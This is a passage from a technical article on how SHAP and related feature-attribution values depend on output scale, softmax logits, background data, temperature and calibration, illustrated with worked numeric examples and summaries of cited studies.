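| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% | 17.51% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.23% | 0.11% | – |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% | 16.81% |
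| 1 | 200 and 100 | 21.33% | 6.94% | 0.30% |

(The dash marks a setting in which the decision is always yes, so every attribution for it is zero.)

When the log-odds vary little, all the predictions lie on a short, almost straight stretch of the logistic curve. Converting to probability is then almost a rescaling, and the disagreements nearly vanish. When the log-odds vary enormously, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, and explaining the probability is much the same as explaining the decision. Most classifiers in use probably fall between these extremes, so the middle rows are the more realistic guide. In those rows, the sign depends on the scale in roughly one case in sixteen, or one in nine.

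The disagreements do not cancel over many predictions. A common measure of a feature's overall importance is the sum of its absolute attributions over all cases. With an intercept of 0 and standard deviations of 5 and 1, x1 is 5 times as important as x2 in log-odds, 6.41 times in probability and 6.26 times for the decision. With standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.01, the ratio is 5.00 in both log-odds and probability.

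These percentages come from simulated data with two independent normal features, and they could be higher or lower for a model with forty correlated features. But the mechanism requires only a nonlinear conversion from log-odds to probabilities and some variation in the background data.

### Does a monotone conversion preserve the sign?

Many users assume that an attribution keeps its sign when the explanation changes from log-odds to probabilities. Zanchi, Bordin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning*, trained an XGBoost classifier to predict which show-jumping horses would reach the elite level and explained it in log-odds. They correctly warn that the size of an attribution is not a change in probability. But they also argue that a positive SHAP value still means the feature raises the predicted probability, because the logistic conversion is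 monotonic.

Switching from log-odds to probabilities can reverse the sign of a SHAP value, even in a model with one feature. Suppose half of the background records have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4. The average is 2, so an instance with log-odds of 1.6 gets a SHAP value of −0.4. The corresponding background probabilities are 0.500 and 0.982, which average 0.741. The instance has a probability of 0.832, so its SHAP value in probability is +0.091.

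The documentation of Seldon, a machine-learning software company, applies the monotonicity argument to the coefficients of a logistic regression. If one variable changes while all the others stay fixed, the odds and the probability move in the same direction. The argument is sound there because it compares two individual outputs. It doesn't extend to SHAP values, which compare an output with an average of many outputs, because an instance can be below the average on one scale and above it on the other.

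A stricter condition guarantees that a feature's attributions on the two scales do not have opposite signs. Suppose the log-odds are a sum of one term per feature, and the instance's term for a feature is at least as high as that feature's term in every background record. Replacing the background value with the instance's value then never lowers the log-odds or the probability, so the feature's attribution cannot be negative on either scale. Likewise, if the instance's term is no higher than any background term, the attribution cannot be positive on either scale. In the running example, features at 0 meet the second condition and the others meet the first. With a single background record, every feature in such a model meets at least one of them.

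Boosted trees usually combine features, so a feature's SHAP attribution can change sign between log-odds and probability even with a single background record. For example, a model's log-odds might be 0 with neither feature known, −1 with only x1 known, 3 with only x2 known and 5 with both. Adding x1 changes the log-odds by −1 or +2, depending on the order, and its attribution is the average, +0.5. In probability, the same two changes are −0.231 and +0.041, so the attribution is −0.095.

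This error probably has little effect on the main findings of Zanchi and colleagues, who rank features by the average size of their attributions and check the ranking with a second method. It matters more when explaining the prediction for a single horse. A buyer who is told that a record of clear rounds raised the horse's chances needs an explanation computed in probabilities.

### Which scale should one explain?

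In the squashing example from the SHAP documentation, the model's log-odds start at 0 and rise by 1 if feature A is above 0 and by 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The instance being explained has both features at 0, so its log-odds are 0. In the background data, 50.6 per cent of records have A above 0 and 6 per cent have B above 1.5, so the log-odds attributions are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B.

In probability, the attributions of A and B become −0.113 and −0.027. The instance has a probability of 0.5, so B's bonus of 100 could add at most 0.5, and only 6 per cent of the background records receive it. B's attribution was twelve times as large as A's in log-odds but is about a quarter as large in probability. Both rankings are correct, because B is overwhelming evidence when it is present but is too rare to change the probability often.

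SHAP's documentation gives a reason for choosing each scale. Log-odds are better for adding and subtracting, and they correspond to evidence. Moving from a probability of 98 per cent to 99.99 per cent takes much more evidence than moving from 50 to 60 per cent (5.32 in log-odds, compared with 0.41). Someone who cares about percentage points should explain the probability instead, since on that scale the first step is only about 2 points and the second is 10.

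The case for log-odds is strongest when the model adds up separate terms on that scale. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) examines one such model, the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which has one term per feature. With two classes and a suitable reference distribution, these terms differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual, so an analyst can check the explanation against the model's own terms. In a probability explanation of the same model, each feature's attribution also depends on the values of all the other features.

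Kumar and Chandran think that what to explain should depend on how the model is used. A bank should explain the probability if it uses the model to estimate default rates, and the decision if it uses the model to accept or reject applicants.

This is convincing for the first bank. Suppose it lends 10,000 dollars to the applicant at (1,1) in the running example and would lose all of it in a default. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars times the probability of default, so the probability attributions of 0.131 and 0.056 become about 1,307 and 558 dollars. The log-odds attributions of 1.0 and 0.5 are not enough to calculate these amounts.

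They acknowledge a drawback of their advice for the second bank, which is that attributions for a yes/no decision jump at the boundary. In the earlier model with an intercept of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, an applicant with x1 = 0.10 and x2 = −0.09 is just accepted, and one with x1 = 0.10 and x2 = −0.11 is just rejected. The decision attributions are +0.28 and +0.22 for the first applicant, and −0.22 and −0.28 for the second. Two nearly identical people would receive opposite explanations, and the accepted applicant would learn that a below-average x2 had helped. The jump reflects a real difference in outcome, but an applicant who wants to know what to improve would learn more from the log-odds.

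How a model is used does not always determine which scale to explain it in. A lender that accepts the hundred safest applicants needs only the order of the predictions, which is the same in log-odds and probabilities, but the two scales can rank the features differently. A model that serves several purposes, such as setting interest rates and screening applications, needs more than one explanation.

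### Several classes

A classifier with more than two classes usually computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies each of these powers by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities do not change. The amount can be any function of the features, so it can differ from one input to the next.

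The attributions do change. Take three classes with logits A = 2·x1, B = x2 and C = 0, with the features distributed as in the running example. At (1,1), the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now subtract 2·x1 from all three logits. The probabilities are the same for every input, but the SHAP values are not:

| Explained output | Original: x1 | Original: x2 | After subtraction: x1 | After subtraction: x2 |
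|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of B | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logit of C | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The original version attributes class A entirely to x1, while in the second x1 contributes nothing to A and counts against B and C. Because the models make identical predictions, testing their accuracy can't show which explanation is better.

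The same problem arises in other attribution methods. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes that adding the same function to all logits can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the training loss, and concludes that individual logits are meaningless. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favor any one version of the logits. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a similar result for heat maps that divide an image classifier's logit among the regions of the image. Adding any pattern to the heat maps leaves the corresponding prediction unchanged, as long as the pattern is the same for every class.

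The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to explain the difference between two logits. Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for this difference equals the difference between the two logits' attributions, and whatever was added to both cancels. The difference is also a natural thing to explain, because it equals the log of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. Setpal and Liu do the same with heat maps, subtracting either another class's map or the average map of all classes from a class's map. Two-class classifiers with a single logit, such as an ordinary XGBoost classifier, don't have the problem, because that logit already compares the two classes.

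Subtraction also clarifies which comparisons between classes make sense. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calls it natural to ask how important one feature is for different classes. With logits, x1 favours A over B by 1.0 in both versions of the model. But its attributions for A and B are 1.0 and 0 in the original version and 0 and −1.0 in the other, so their absolute sizes can't show whether x1 matters more to A than to B.

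*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to all the classes at once. The method takes the logs of the ratios between the predicted probabilities, averages and subtracts them, and converts the result back, so each feature's attribution is a set of proportions that add up to one. In the example, x1 gets 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 for A, B and C, so it multiplies the ratio of A's probability to that of each other class by 2.72. Multiplying the baseline proportions by those of x1 and x2, class by class, and rescaling the results to add up to one gives exactly the predicted probabilities.

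Noé and colleagues prove that only this attribution satisfies linearity, symmetry (equal treatment of features that contribute equally) and local accuracy when one adds and subtracts log-ratios. The theorem assumes log-ratios, so it does not show that they are a better choice than probabilities.

Explaining the probabilities directly also removes the ambiguity, since softmax cancels any amount added equally to all the logits. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) recommends this for methods that trace a prediction back through a neural network. It reports that starting from the softmax output ties the explanation more closely to the prediction, and that the approach also works well on newer image models. The drawback for SHAP, as with two classes, is that the values then depend on the curve that converts scores to probabilities as well as on the scores themselves.

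### Learning the scale from data

Instead of choosing a scale, one could let an algorithm look for the scale on which the features' contributions add up best. Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes a method of this kind, called sparse isotonic Shapley regression. It explains a model as a whole, so the quantity it divides is usually a measure of performance, such as accuracy or error when only some of the features are available. Call this payoff v(S) for a set of features S, measured from the payoff of the empty set. The method looks for an increasing function T and one number γ(j) for each feature j such that

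T(v(S)) ≈ sum of γ(j) over the features j in S

for as many sets as possible, using the same weights that turn a regression into a calculation of Shapley values. Two steps alternate:

1. Hold the transformed payoffs fixed and improve the numbers γ(j). Keep only a chosen number of the largest, set the others to zero, and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1.
2. Hold the numbers fixed and update the transformed payoffs by isotonic regression, which finds the closest values that preserve the original order of the payoffs.

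The analyst never has to specify a formula for T. In simulations, the method recovered several known transformations closely, including roots, logarithms and exponentials.

Tests on real data compared two payoffs for the same model. For a boosted model of Boston house prices, one payoff was the negative of the mean squared error and the other was an exponential function of it that penalises large errors less. Ordinary Shapley values changed considerably between the two. Distance to employment centres rose from a minor feature to the leading one, and the values of several features became negative. The new method gave nearly the same attributions for both payoffs. In a credit model, the ordinary Shapley value for length of residence was negative and became almost four times as large under a risk-averse payoff, while the new method kept it near zero.

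This stability is partly built into the method, because the fitting problem uses only the order of the payoffs, and both payoffs in each tested pair rank the feature sets the same way. In principle, any increasing transformation of the payoffs leaves the solution unchanged. However, the algorithm starts from the payoffs' actual values, and different starting points might lead it to different solutions.

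The method does not reconcile log-odds with probabilities, because log-odds are converted to probabilities before the averaging, and T acts on the averages. In Kumar and Chandran's model with both features at their means, the average log-odds are 1 for every set of features, while the average probabilities range from 0.642 to 0.735, so no function of the average log-odds can produce the average probabilities.

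Order alone may also be too little information. Fitting the same equation to the running example's four average probabilities at (1,1) requires only that x1 get a larger positive number than x2, so ratios of 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 both fit perfectly. More features add comparisons between sets, which narrow the range of ratios that fit, but the number of sets doubles with each feature. The credit model had 20 features and over a million sets, and the analysis used a sample of 1,000 of them.

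If two features reinforce each other, a suitable transformation T can make their joint effect look like a sum, and a real interaction disappears from the explanation. Jialai She argues that many apparent interactions are distortions of the payoff and that the method is meant to remove them. We cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether an interaction is real or a distortion.

The method also assumes roughly normal errors on the transformed scale. Its accuracy falls as noise increases. In simulations with three relevant features out of 25, it found all three at low and moderate noise, but on average only 62 per cent of them at the highest noise level.

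## Can values be compared between a low and a high prediction of the same model?

If the model, the output scale and the background data are the same, SHAP values for two predictions have the same units and start from the same baseline. In the running example, x1 has a log-odds attribution of 1.0 at (1,1) and −1.0 at (0,1), so it moved the two predictions equally far from the average, in opposite directions. Because the baseline cancels when you subtract one explanation from the other, the differences between the attributions add up to the difference between the predictions, which here is 3 − 1 = 2.

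LIME coefficients are harder to compare. The default coding depends on each instance's own bins and categories, so two equal coefficients can refer to different changes in the feature.

Even with SHAP, equal attributions for two predictions can stand for very different changes in probability or price.

### Ceiling effects near 0 and 1

The effect of an increase of 1 in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting point:

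| Starting probability | After adding 1 to the log-odds | Change | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | +0.017 | 2.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | +0.075 | 2.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | +0.231 | 1.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.981 | +0.031 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | +0.006 | 1.01 |

A given log-odds attribution changes the probability most near 0.5 and less towards 0 and 1. Near 0, a rise of less than two percentage points can still multiply a patient's risk by 2.7, so a small change in probability can be important.

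In the running example, x2 = 1 has a log-odds attribution of 0.5 at both (1,1) and (0,1). Its probability attribution at (1,1) was 0.056. At (0,1), the average probabilities are:

| Known features | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.766 |
| x1 = 0 only | 0.616 |
| x2 = 1 only | 0.842 |
| Both | 0.731 |

Adding x2 first raises the average by 0.076, and adding it second raises it by 0.116 (calculated before rounding). The attribution is the mean of the two, 0.096. The same feature value therefore has the same log-odds attribution at both points, but its probability attribution is 1.7 times as large at (0,1) as at (1,1).

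*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes a feature's significance in deciding a prediction as proportional to the size of its SHAP value. When SHAP values are in log-odds, this is true of the feature's contribution to the log-odds but not of its effect on the probability.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example from language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Removing one flag from the input lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.154.

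A model can rely on a feature that has a small probability attribution when the predicted probability is close to 1. Delaunay also tested rules in which either of two triggers was enough to produce an answer. When both are present, removing one barely changes the probability. KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 89.3 to 100 per cent of cases in log-odds, compared with 57.1 to 82.1 per cent in probability. For rules that required both triggers, it performed about equally well on the two scales.

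### Prices and percentages

Attributions can depend on how high the prediction is even when the output has no upper limit, as with a price. In the linear house-price model used earlier, an extra square metre adds 2,000 dollars to any house. In many other price models, features multiply the price, so the same change in a feature shifts a high price by more dollars than a low one.

Suppose a basic house costs 200,000 dollars, a central location triples the price, and a garden adds 20 per cent. In the background data, half the houses are central, half have a garden, and the two features are independent. The four possible prices are 200,000, 240,000, 600,000 and 720,000 dollars, with an average of 440,000. For two houses with gardens, the results are:

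| | Central house | Outlying house |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted price | 720,000 | 240,000 |
| Predicted price without the garden | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| SHAP value of the garden, in dollars | +50,000 | +30,000 |
| SHAP value of the garden, in log price | +0.091 | +0.091 |

Adding the garden first raises the average price by 40,000 dollars for either house. Adding it second raises the price by 60,000 dollars for the central house and 20,000 for the outlying one.

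Removing the garden would lower the price of the expensive house three times as much, but its SHAP value is less than three times as large because the first step, which has half the weight, is the same for both houses. The same averaging reduces the ceiling effect in the running example. Changing x2 from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.072 at (1,1) and by 0.231 at (0,1), while the SHAP values of x2 at those points are much closer together, at 0.056 and 0.096.

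In a model of log price, an attribution of 0.1 multiplies the predicted price by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5 per cent at any price level. An attribution of −0.1 lowers the predicted price by about 9.5 per cent.

*X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) reports these factors directly. It calculates Shapley values for the log of the prediction and raises e to the power of each one, so the baseline times all the factors equals the prediction. In one example, the predicted value of a house in Boston is 0.91 times the baseline, and the factors include 0.91 for the share of lower-status residents and 1.02 for the age of the buildings. The baseline is now a geometric mean, about 379,000 dollars instead of 440,000 in the garden example.

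Insurers often work with factors too. In their lecture notes on insurance models, Mayer and Lorentzen compute SHAP values for the log of the expected number of claims per year. For an 18-year-old driver with a new car, the car's age has a SHAP value of 0.862, which corresponds to a factor of 2.37. This factor would add 0.13 claims to the baseline of 0.093 claims a year, but it accounts for 0.33 of the 0.57 claims predicted for this driver. An insurer needs the factor to set a premium relative to other drivers, but it needs the difference in claims to estimate how many claims it will have to pay.

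### Averages, clusters and cut-offs

Mean absolute SHAP averages the absolute values of a feature's attributions over many records, so records with large attributions contribute more to it. Because of local accuracy, the absolute values of a record's attributions add up to at least the distance between its prediction and the baseline. Records with predictions far from the baseline therefore tend to contribute more to the mean, although records with predictions near the baseline can also have large attributions that cancel each other out.

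In the garden example, the mean absolute SHAP value of the garden is 40,000 dollars. The mean is 50,000 dollars for central houses and 30,000 for outlying ones, so central houses account for five eighths of the total. If the SHAP values are computed for log price instead, every house contributes equally to the mean.

The weighting can be far more uneven for rare events. Suppose a model has one feature, and the background data are a single record with predicted log-odds of −4 (a probability of 0.018). Two other records have predicted log-odds of −8 and 0. The feature's log-odds attributions for these two records are −4 and +4, so the records count equally. Its probability attributions are −0.018 and +0.482, so the second record counts 27 times as much as the first.

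The choice of output scale can change which features appear most important. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), a summary plot orders the leading features differently in log-odds and in probability. The plot's probability values come from rescaling the log-odds explanations, which shrinks attributions more for extreme predictions. Features that matter mainly in those predictions can therefore fall in the ranking.

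Squaring the attributions before averaging gives the largest ones even more weight. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for finding differences between causal networks, takes the square root of the average squared SHAP value. For a linear model whose features are independent and have a variance of 1, the result is the absolute value of each feature's coefficient, a standard measure of importance in linear models.

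Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP can give the opposite order from ranking them by root-mean-square SHAP. For example, a linear model might have a common binary feature that is 1 for half the records and has a weight of 1, and a rare one that is 1 for one record in a hundred and has a weight of 10. The common feature scores 0.5 on both measures, while the rare feature scores 0.20 on mean absolute SHAP and 0.99 on root-mean-square SHAP.

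Analysts also group records by their attributions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced this as "supervised clustering". One advantage is that the attributions of age and income are in the same units even though the features are not. But the distances between records still depend on the output scale. In the running example's log-odds attributions, the distance from (0,0) to (0,1) and the distance from (1,0) to (1,1) are both 1.0. In probability, they are 0.195 and 0.118, so a clustering algorithm would be more likely to group the two high predictions, (1,0) and (1,1), together.

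A fixed cut-off has the same problem. Reporting only probability attributions above 0.06 would include x2 at (0,1) but not at (1,1). Changes in data preparation, such as binning ages, can also push values across a cut-off. Patel warns that reporting only a rank correlation can hide such changes.

### How people read the sizes

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research that used SHAP or LIME. It found that 97.8 per cent of the papers interpreted attributions as the strength of a feature's influence, and 75.4 per cent as its direction. One of the claims it calls controversial is that people with larger SHAP values for a feature are more likely to have the outcome. This can be false for a given pair of people. In the running example, the log-odds attribution of x2 is higher at (0,1) than at (1,0) (0.5 versus −0.5), but the probability is lower (0.731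 versus 0.881).

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, studied how 46 people with technical backgrounds read explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. They gave 22 participants SHAP plots and the other 24 LIME plots, and replaced the feature names with codes so that participants could not rely on what they knew about house prices. Each SHAP plot had an axis scaled to its own prediction, so a small attribution could have a long bar. Eight of the 22 SHAP users said the inconsistent scaling had fooled them.

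Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which would stop readers from mistaking a small attribution for a large one. But equal log-odds attributions would then have bars of equal length even when they change the probability by different amounts. Showing the predicted probability beside each plot would help readers account for this.

SHAP users' average comprehension score fell from 8.18 for a confident prediction to 5.55 for one nearer the decision boundary, while LIME users' scores did not differ significantly between the two. The study used only one test case of each kind, so another difference between the cases could explain the drop.

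In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about SHAP explanations of a credit score. The participants generally identified the most influential features correctly, but four thought that the sign and size of an attribution showed what would happen if the feature changed, which a SHAP value does not show.

In a follow-up online study with 316 participants, 54 people saw only a SHAP explanation and a short note about it. They correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions whose answers were in the explanation, but 49.3 per cent of all questions. This implies a score of about 37 per cent on the questions whose correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". In another group, a chatbot that explained what the SHAP explanation could not show and offered a more suitable one raised the overall score to 76.0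 per cent.

Neither study asked people to compare equal log-odds attributions at different probabilities, so neither measures how common that mistake is.

### Explaining the difference between two instances

To find out why one house costs more than another, a user can explain the difference directly. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024) points out that showing two separate explanations does not answer "Why A rather than B?"

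Subtracting one SHAP explanation from the other sometimes gives an odd result. The probability differs by 0.222 between (1,1) and (0,1). Subtracting the probability attributions assigns 0.261 to x1 and −0.040 to x2, even though x2 is the same in both instances (the sum is off slightly because of rounding).

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, avoid this with pairwise Shapley values. They replace the background data with one chosen instance, called the reference, so that

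v(S) = the model's output with the features in S taken from the instance and the rest from the reference

and then apply the usual Shapley formula. With (0,1) as the reference for (1,1), x1 gets the whole 0.222 and x2 gets zero. A feature with the same value in both instances always gets zero, and swapping the instances reverses every sign.

When SHAP fills in absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones, each SHAP value is the average of the feature's pairwise attributions over all the background records. At (1,1), the pairwise attributions of x2 are 0.151 with (0,0) as the reference, 0.072 with (1,0), and zero with each of the other two records. Their average is 0.056, which is the ordinary SHAP value of x2.

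Xu and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of more than 560,000 home sales in King County, Washington. They trained a random forest on the sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and explained its predictions for December 2023. To express the effect of floor area in dollars per square foot, they divided each pairwise attribution by the difference in area between the two homes. For ordinary SHAP, they divided the difference between the two homes' SHAP values by the same difference.

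| Method | Mean, dollars per sq ft | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ignoring dependence between features | 172 | 239 |
| SHAP, conditional on the known features | 234 | 244 |
| Pairwise, random reference | 191 | 135 |
| Pairwise, comparable home as reference | 189 | 139 |

For the random references, Xu and colleagues reused the pairs from the ordinary SHAP calculation. The values computed with these references varied no more than those computed with comparable homes, so the smaller spread comes from the pairwise calculation, not from the matching. A smaller spread doesn't prove the values are more accurate, since an extra square foot may be worth more in some homes than in others.

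In one explanation, a home is 430 square feet smaller than its comparable, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000. That is about $63 per square foot, a third of the average.

The division becomes unreliable when two homes have nearly the same area. In a smooth model, the pairwise attribution shrinks along with the difference in area, so the ratio approaches a slope. But two homes with the same area can have different ordinary SHAP values for it, because the effect of area depends on other features, so the ratio can become enormous as the difference in area shrinks. This may explain part of the larger spread.

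A random forest makes the problem worse because its predictions change in steps. If the predicted price jumps by 5,000 dollars at 1,500 square feet, comparing homes of 1,499 and 1,501 square feet gives 2,500 dollars per square foot, while comparing homes of 1,501 and 1,503 gives zero. Xu and colleagues treat the ratio as zero when the areas are identical but give no rule for nearly identical areas.

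*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) addresses a similar problem in DeepLIFT, an explanation method for neural networks that also divides contributions by input differences. When a difference is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead. This wouldn't work for a random forest, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. An analyst could require a minimum difference in area before dividing, or report the undivided amount in dollars.

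### When an average is the better comparison

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as explaining why a prediction differs from the average. A bank needs this kind of explanation when it wants to know why an applicant's risk is unusual among its customers. A pairwise explanation would depend on which other customer the bank chose for comparison, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual case may have no good match.

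An average is also a better baseline for comparing many records, because they all share it. If two homes each lose 27,000 dollars for their size but are measured against different comparables, those amounts have different starting points.

Attributions from successive pairwise comparisons also don't necessarily sum to the attribution from a direct comparison. Comparing (1,1) directly with (0,0) gives x2 a probability attribution of 0.151, but going from (0,0) to (0,1) and then to (1,1) gives it 0.231 + 0 = 0.231.

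An average may not describe any real case. No record in the running example has the average probability of 0.766. In skewed data, a few extreme predictions can also pull the mean away from typical cases, which is one reason *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) proposes a version of SHAP based on the median.

An average over a narrower group is sometimes more useful than a single reference or an average over the whole population. A rejected applicant may learn more from a comparison with accepted applicants than from one with all applicants. The lender can still compare attributions between rejected applicants if it uses the same accepted group as background data for all of them.

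## Can values be compared between two models?

Two models can give a feature different attributions for the same person for reasons unrelated to how much each model relies on it. The attributions may be in different units, as with an XGBoost model in log-odds and a random forest in probabilities. Converting both to the same output scale removes that difference, but the attributions may still differ because the analysts used different background data or explainers, because one model has a higher baseline or makes more confident predictions, or because one has a predictor that the other lacks.

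Each row of the table below makes one change to the running example or its background data and gives the SHAP values at (1,1).

| Change | Log-odds: x1 | Log-odds: x2 | Probability: x1 | Probability: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.056 |
| Background data with x1 = 1 in 90 per cent of records | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 2 added to the log-odds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
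| Log-odds divided by 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.048 |
| x1 left out of the model | – | 0.435 | – | 0.076 |

### Background data and explainers

The model is unchanged in the second row. Two banks could buy the same credit model, each use its own customers as the background records, and rank different features first for the same applicant, x1 at one bank and x2 at the other. Using the same background records for both explanations prevents this, but the attributions are then contrasts with the population those records represent.

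The explainer matters as well. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine two models that recommend applicants to a moving company. The first model recommends every man, and the second recommends only men who are good at lifting. In the data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, both models output 1. Merrick and Taly calculated his exact Shapley values under four ways of filling in missing features:

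| Missing features come from | First model: male | First model: lifting | Second model: male | Second model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that match the known features (SHAP's original definition) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All records (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature's own distribution, separately (a method called QII) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values, equally often (a method called IME) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

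In every row, "male" has a larger attribution in the first model than in the second. But an analyst who used KernelSHAP for the first model and IME for the second would compare 0.10 with 0.375 and conclude the opposite.

With this kind of averaging, a nonzero attribution also does not prove that a model uses the feature. In the first row, lifting gets an attribution of 0.05 in a model that ignores it, because every good lifter in these data is a man.

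Redundant columns cause a similar problem. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examines a benchmark for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company. One column, total charges, is nearly a linear function of the other numeric columns. Dropping it makes no detectable difference to accuracy, yet it appears in the top ten of every importance ranking. The version of TreeSHAP that uses the paths through the trees instead of background data splits the credit between total charges and the columns that nearly determine it. One of those columns can therefore have a lower attribution in one model than in another just because the first model also includes total charges.

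### More and less confident models

Suppose a second model's log-odds are those of the running example divided by a temperature of 2. Both models rank the four possible cases the same way, and they make the same decisions if the threshold is halved too. But the second model is less confident. At (1,1) its probability is 0.818, compared with 0.953 for the first.

The log-odds attributions halve because the log-odds themselves are halved. The probability attributions fall by only 22 per cent for x1 and 14 per cent for x2, so their ratio moves from 2.34 to 2.14, closer to the ratio of 2 between the log-odds attributions. This happens because a higher temperature moves the log-odds towards zero, where the logistic curve is almost straight.

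In other models, dividing the log-odds by a temperature can reverse the order of the probability attributions. In the squashing example from SHAP's documentation, features A and B have attributions of −0.113 and −0.027. A temperature of 5 changes these to −0.024 and −0.029, so B's attribution is now larger in magnitude.

A less confident model can have larger probability attributions than a more confident one. If a feature raises the log-odds from 3 to 6, the probability rises by 0.045. With a temperature of 2, the same feature raises the log-odds from 1.5 to 3, and the probability rises by 0.135.

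Temperatures of this size occur in practice. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) fitted a temperature of 2.28 to a classifier of medical images. This lowered the classifier's average top probability only from 96.9 to 91.8 per cent, but dividing the logits by 2.28 shrinks any attribution measured in logits by 56 per cent.

Whether the halved attributions are an artefact depends on how people use the model. They are an artefact for a lender that accepts the hundred safest applicants, because it would accept the same people with either model. But they reflect a real difference for a lender that estimates losses, because the expected loss on the 10,000-dollar loan at (1,1) is about 9,530 dollars with the first model and 8,180 with the second.

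Outcome data can show which model's confidence is justified. If 95.3 per cent of applicants at (1,1) default, and the other three groups also match the first model, the second model is underconfident. Fitting a temperature to the second model would then give 0.5, which restores the log-odds attributions of 1.0 and 0.5. If a gap between two models disappears after an analyst recalibrates both on the same records, the gap came from a difference in confidence.

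*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that recalibration with an increasing function preserves threshold decisions, apart from ties, and adds no information about the outcome. Recalibration can therefore change the sizes of attributions without changing how well the model separates one case from another.

### Class weights and resampling

Analysts often give rare positive cases extra weight in training. If each positive case counts 7.4 times, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly has odds 7.4 times too high, which adds 2 to every predicted log-odds. In the third row of the first table, the log-odds baseline rises from 1.5 to 3.5 and the log-odds attributions stay the same, but the probability attributions fall by more than three quarters.

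Changing the temperature affects log-odds attributions most, while class weighting may affect only the probability attributions. A temperature cannot undo class weighting, because dividing log-odds of 0 by any number still gives 0. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* warns against relying on a single temperature for class-weighted tree models and reports that isotonic regression from scores to observed frequencies worked better.

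Resampling can have much the same effect as weighting. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) trained a boosted model on German credit data with and without SMOTE, a method that adds synthetic cases of the rarer class. SMOTE harmed calibration, but the two models' feature rankings by mean absolute SHAP had a correlation of 0.96, and the top features kept roughly the same values.

The paper describes these SHAP values as explaining probabilities and computed with the path-dependent version of TreeExplainer, a combination that SHAP's documentation rules out. If the values were in log-odds instead, we would expect them to be stable, because adding a constant to a model's log-odds does not change its SHAP values. The test covered one dataset, so SMOTE may change attributions more on others.

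### What recalibration does to explanations

A model calibrated on complete records may still be miscalibrated on the incomplete ones that SHAP and LIME create. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) tested this on neural networks for tables and images. They replaced some of each table row's features with those features' averages, blacked out or blurred parts of each image, and compared the predicted probabilities with the true classes.

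Fitting one temperature to complete records, the usual practice, often made matters worse. It raised the worst calibration error in seven of the eight tests on tables and two of the eight on images. Decker and colleagues propose a method called ReCalX, which works as follows:

1. Group the incomplete records by the share of features that are missing.
2. Fit a separate temperature to each group, using validation records with known classes.
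3. While computing the explanation, divide the model's logits by the temperature for the current share of missing features.

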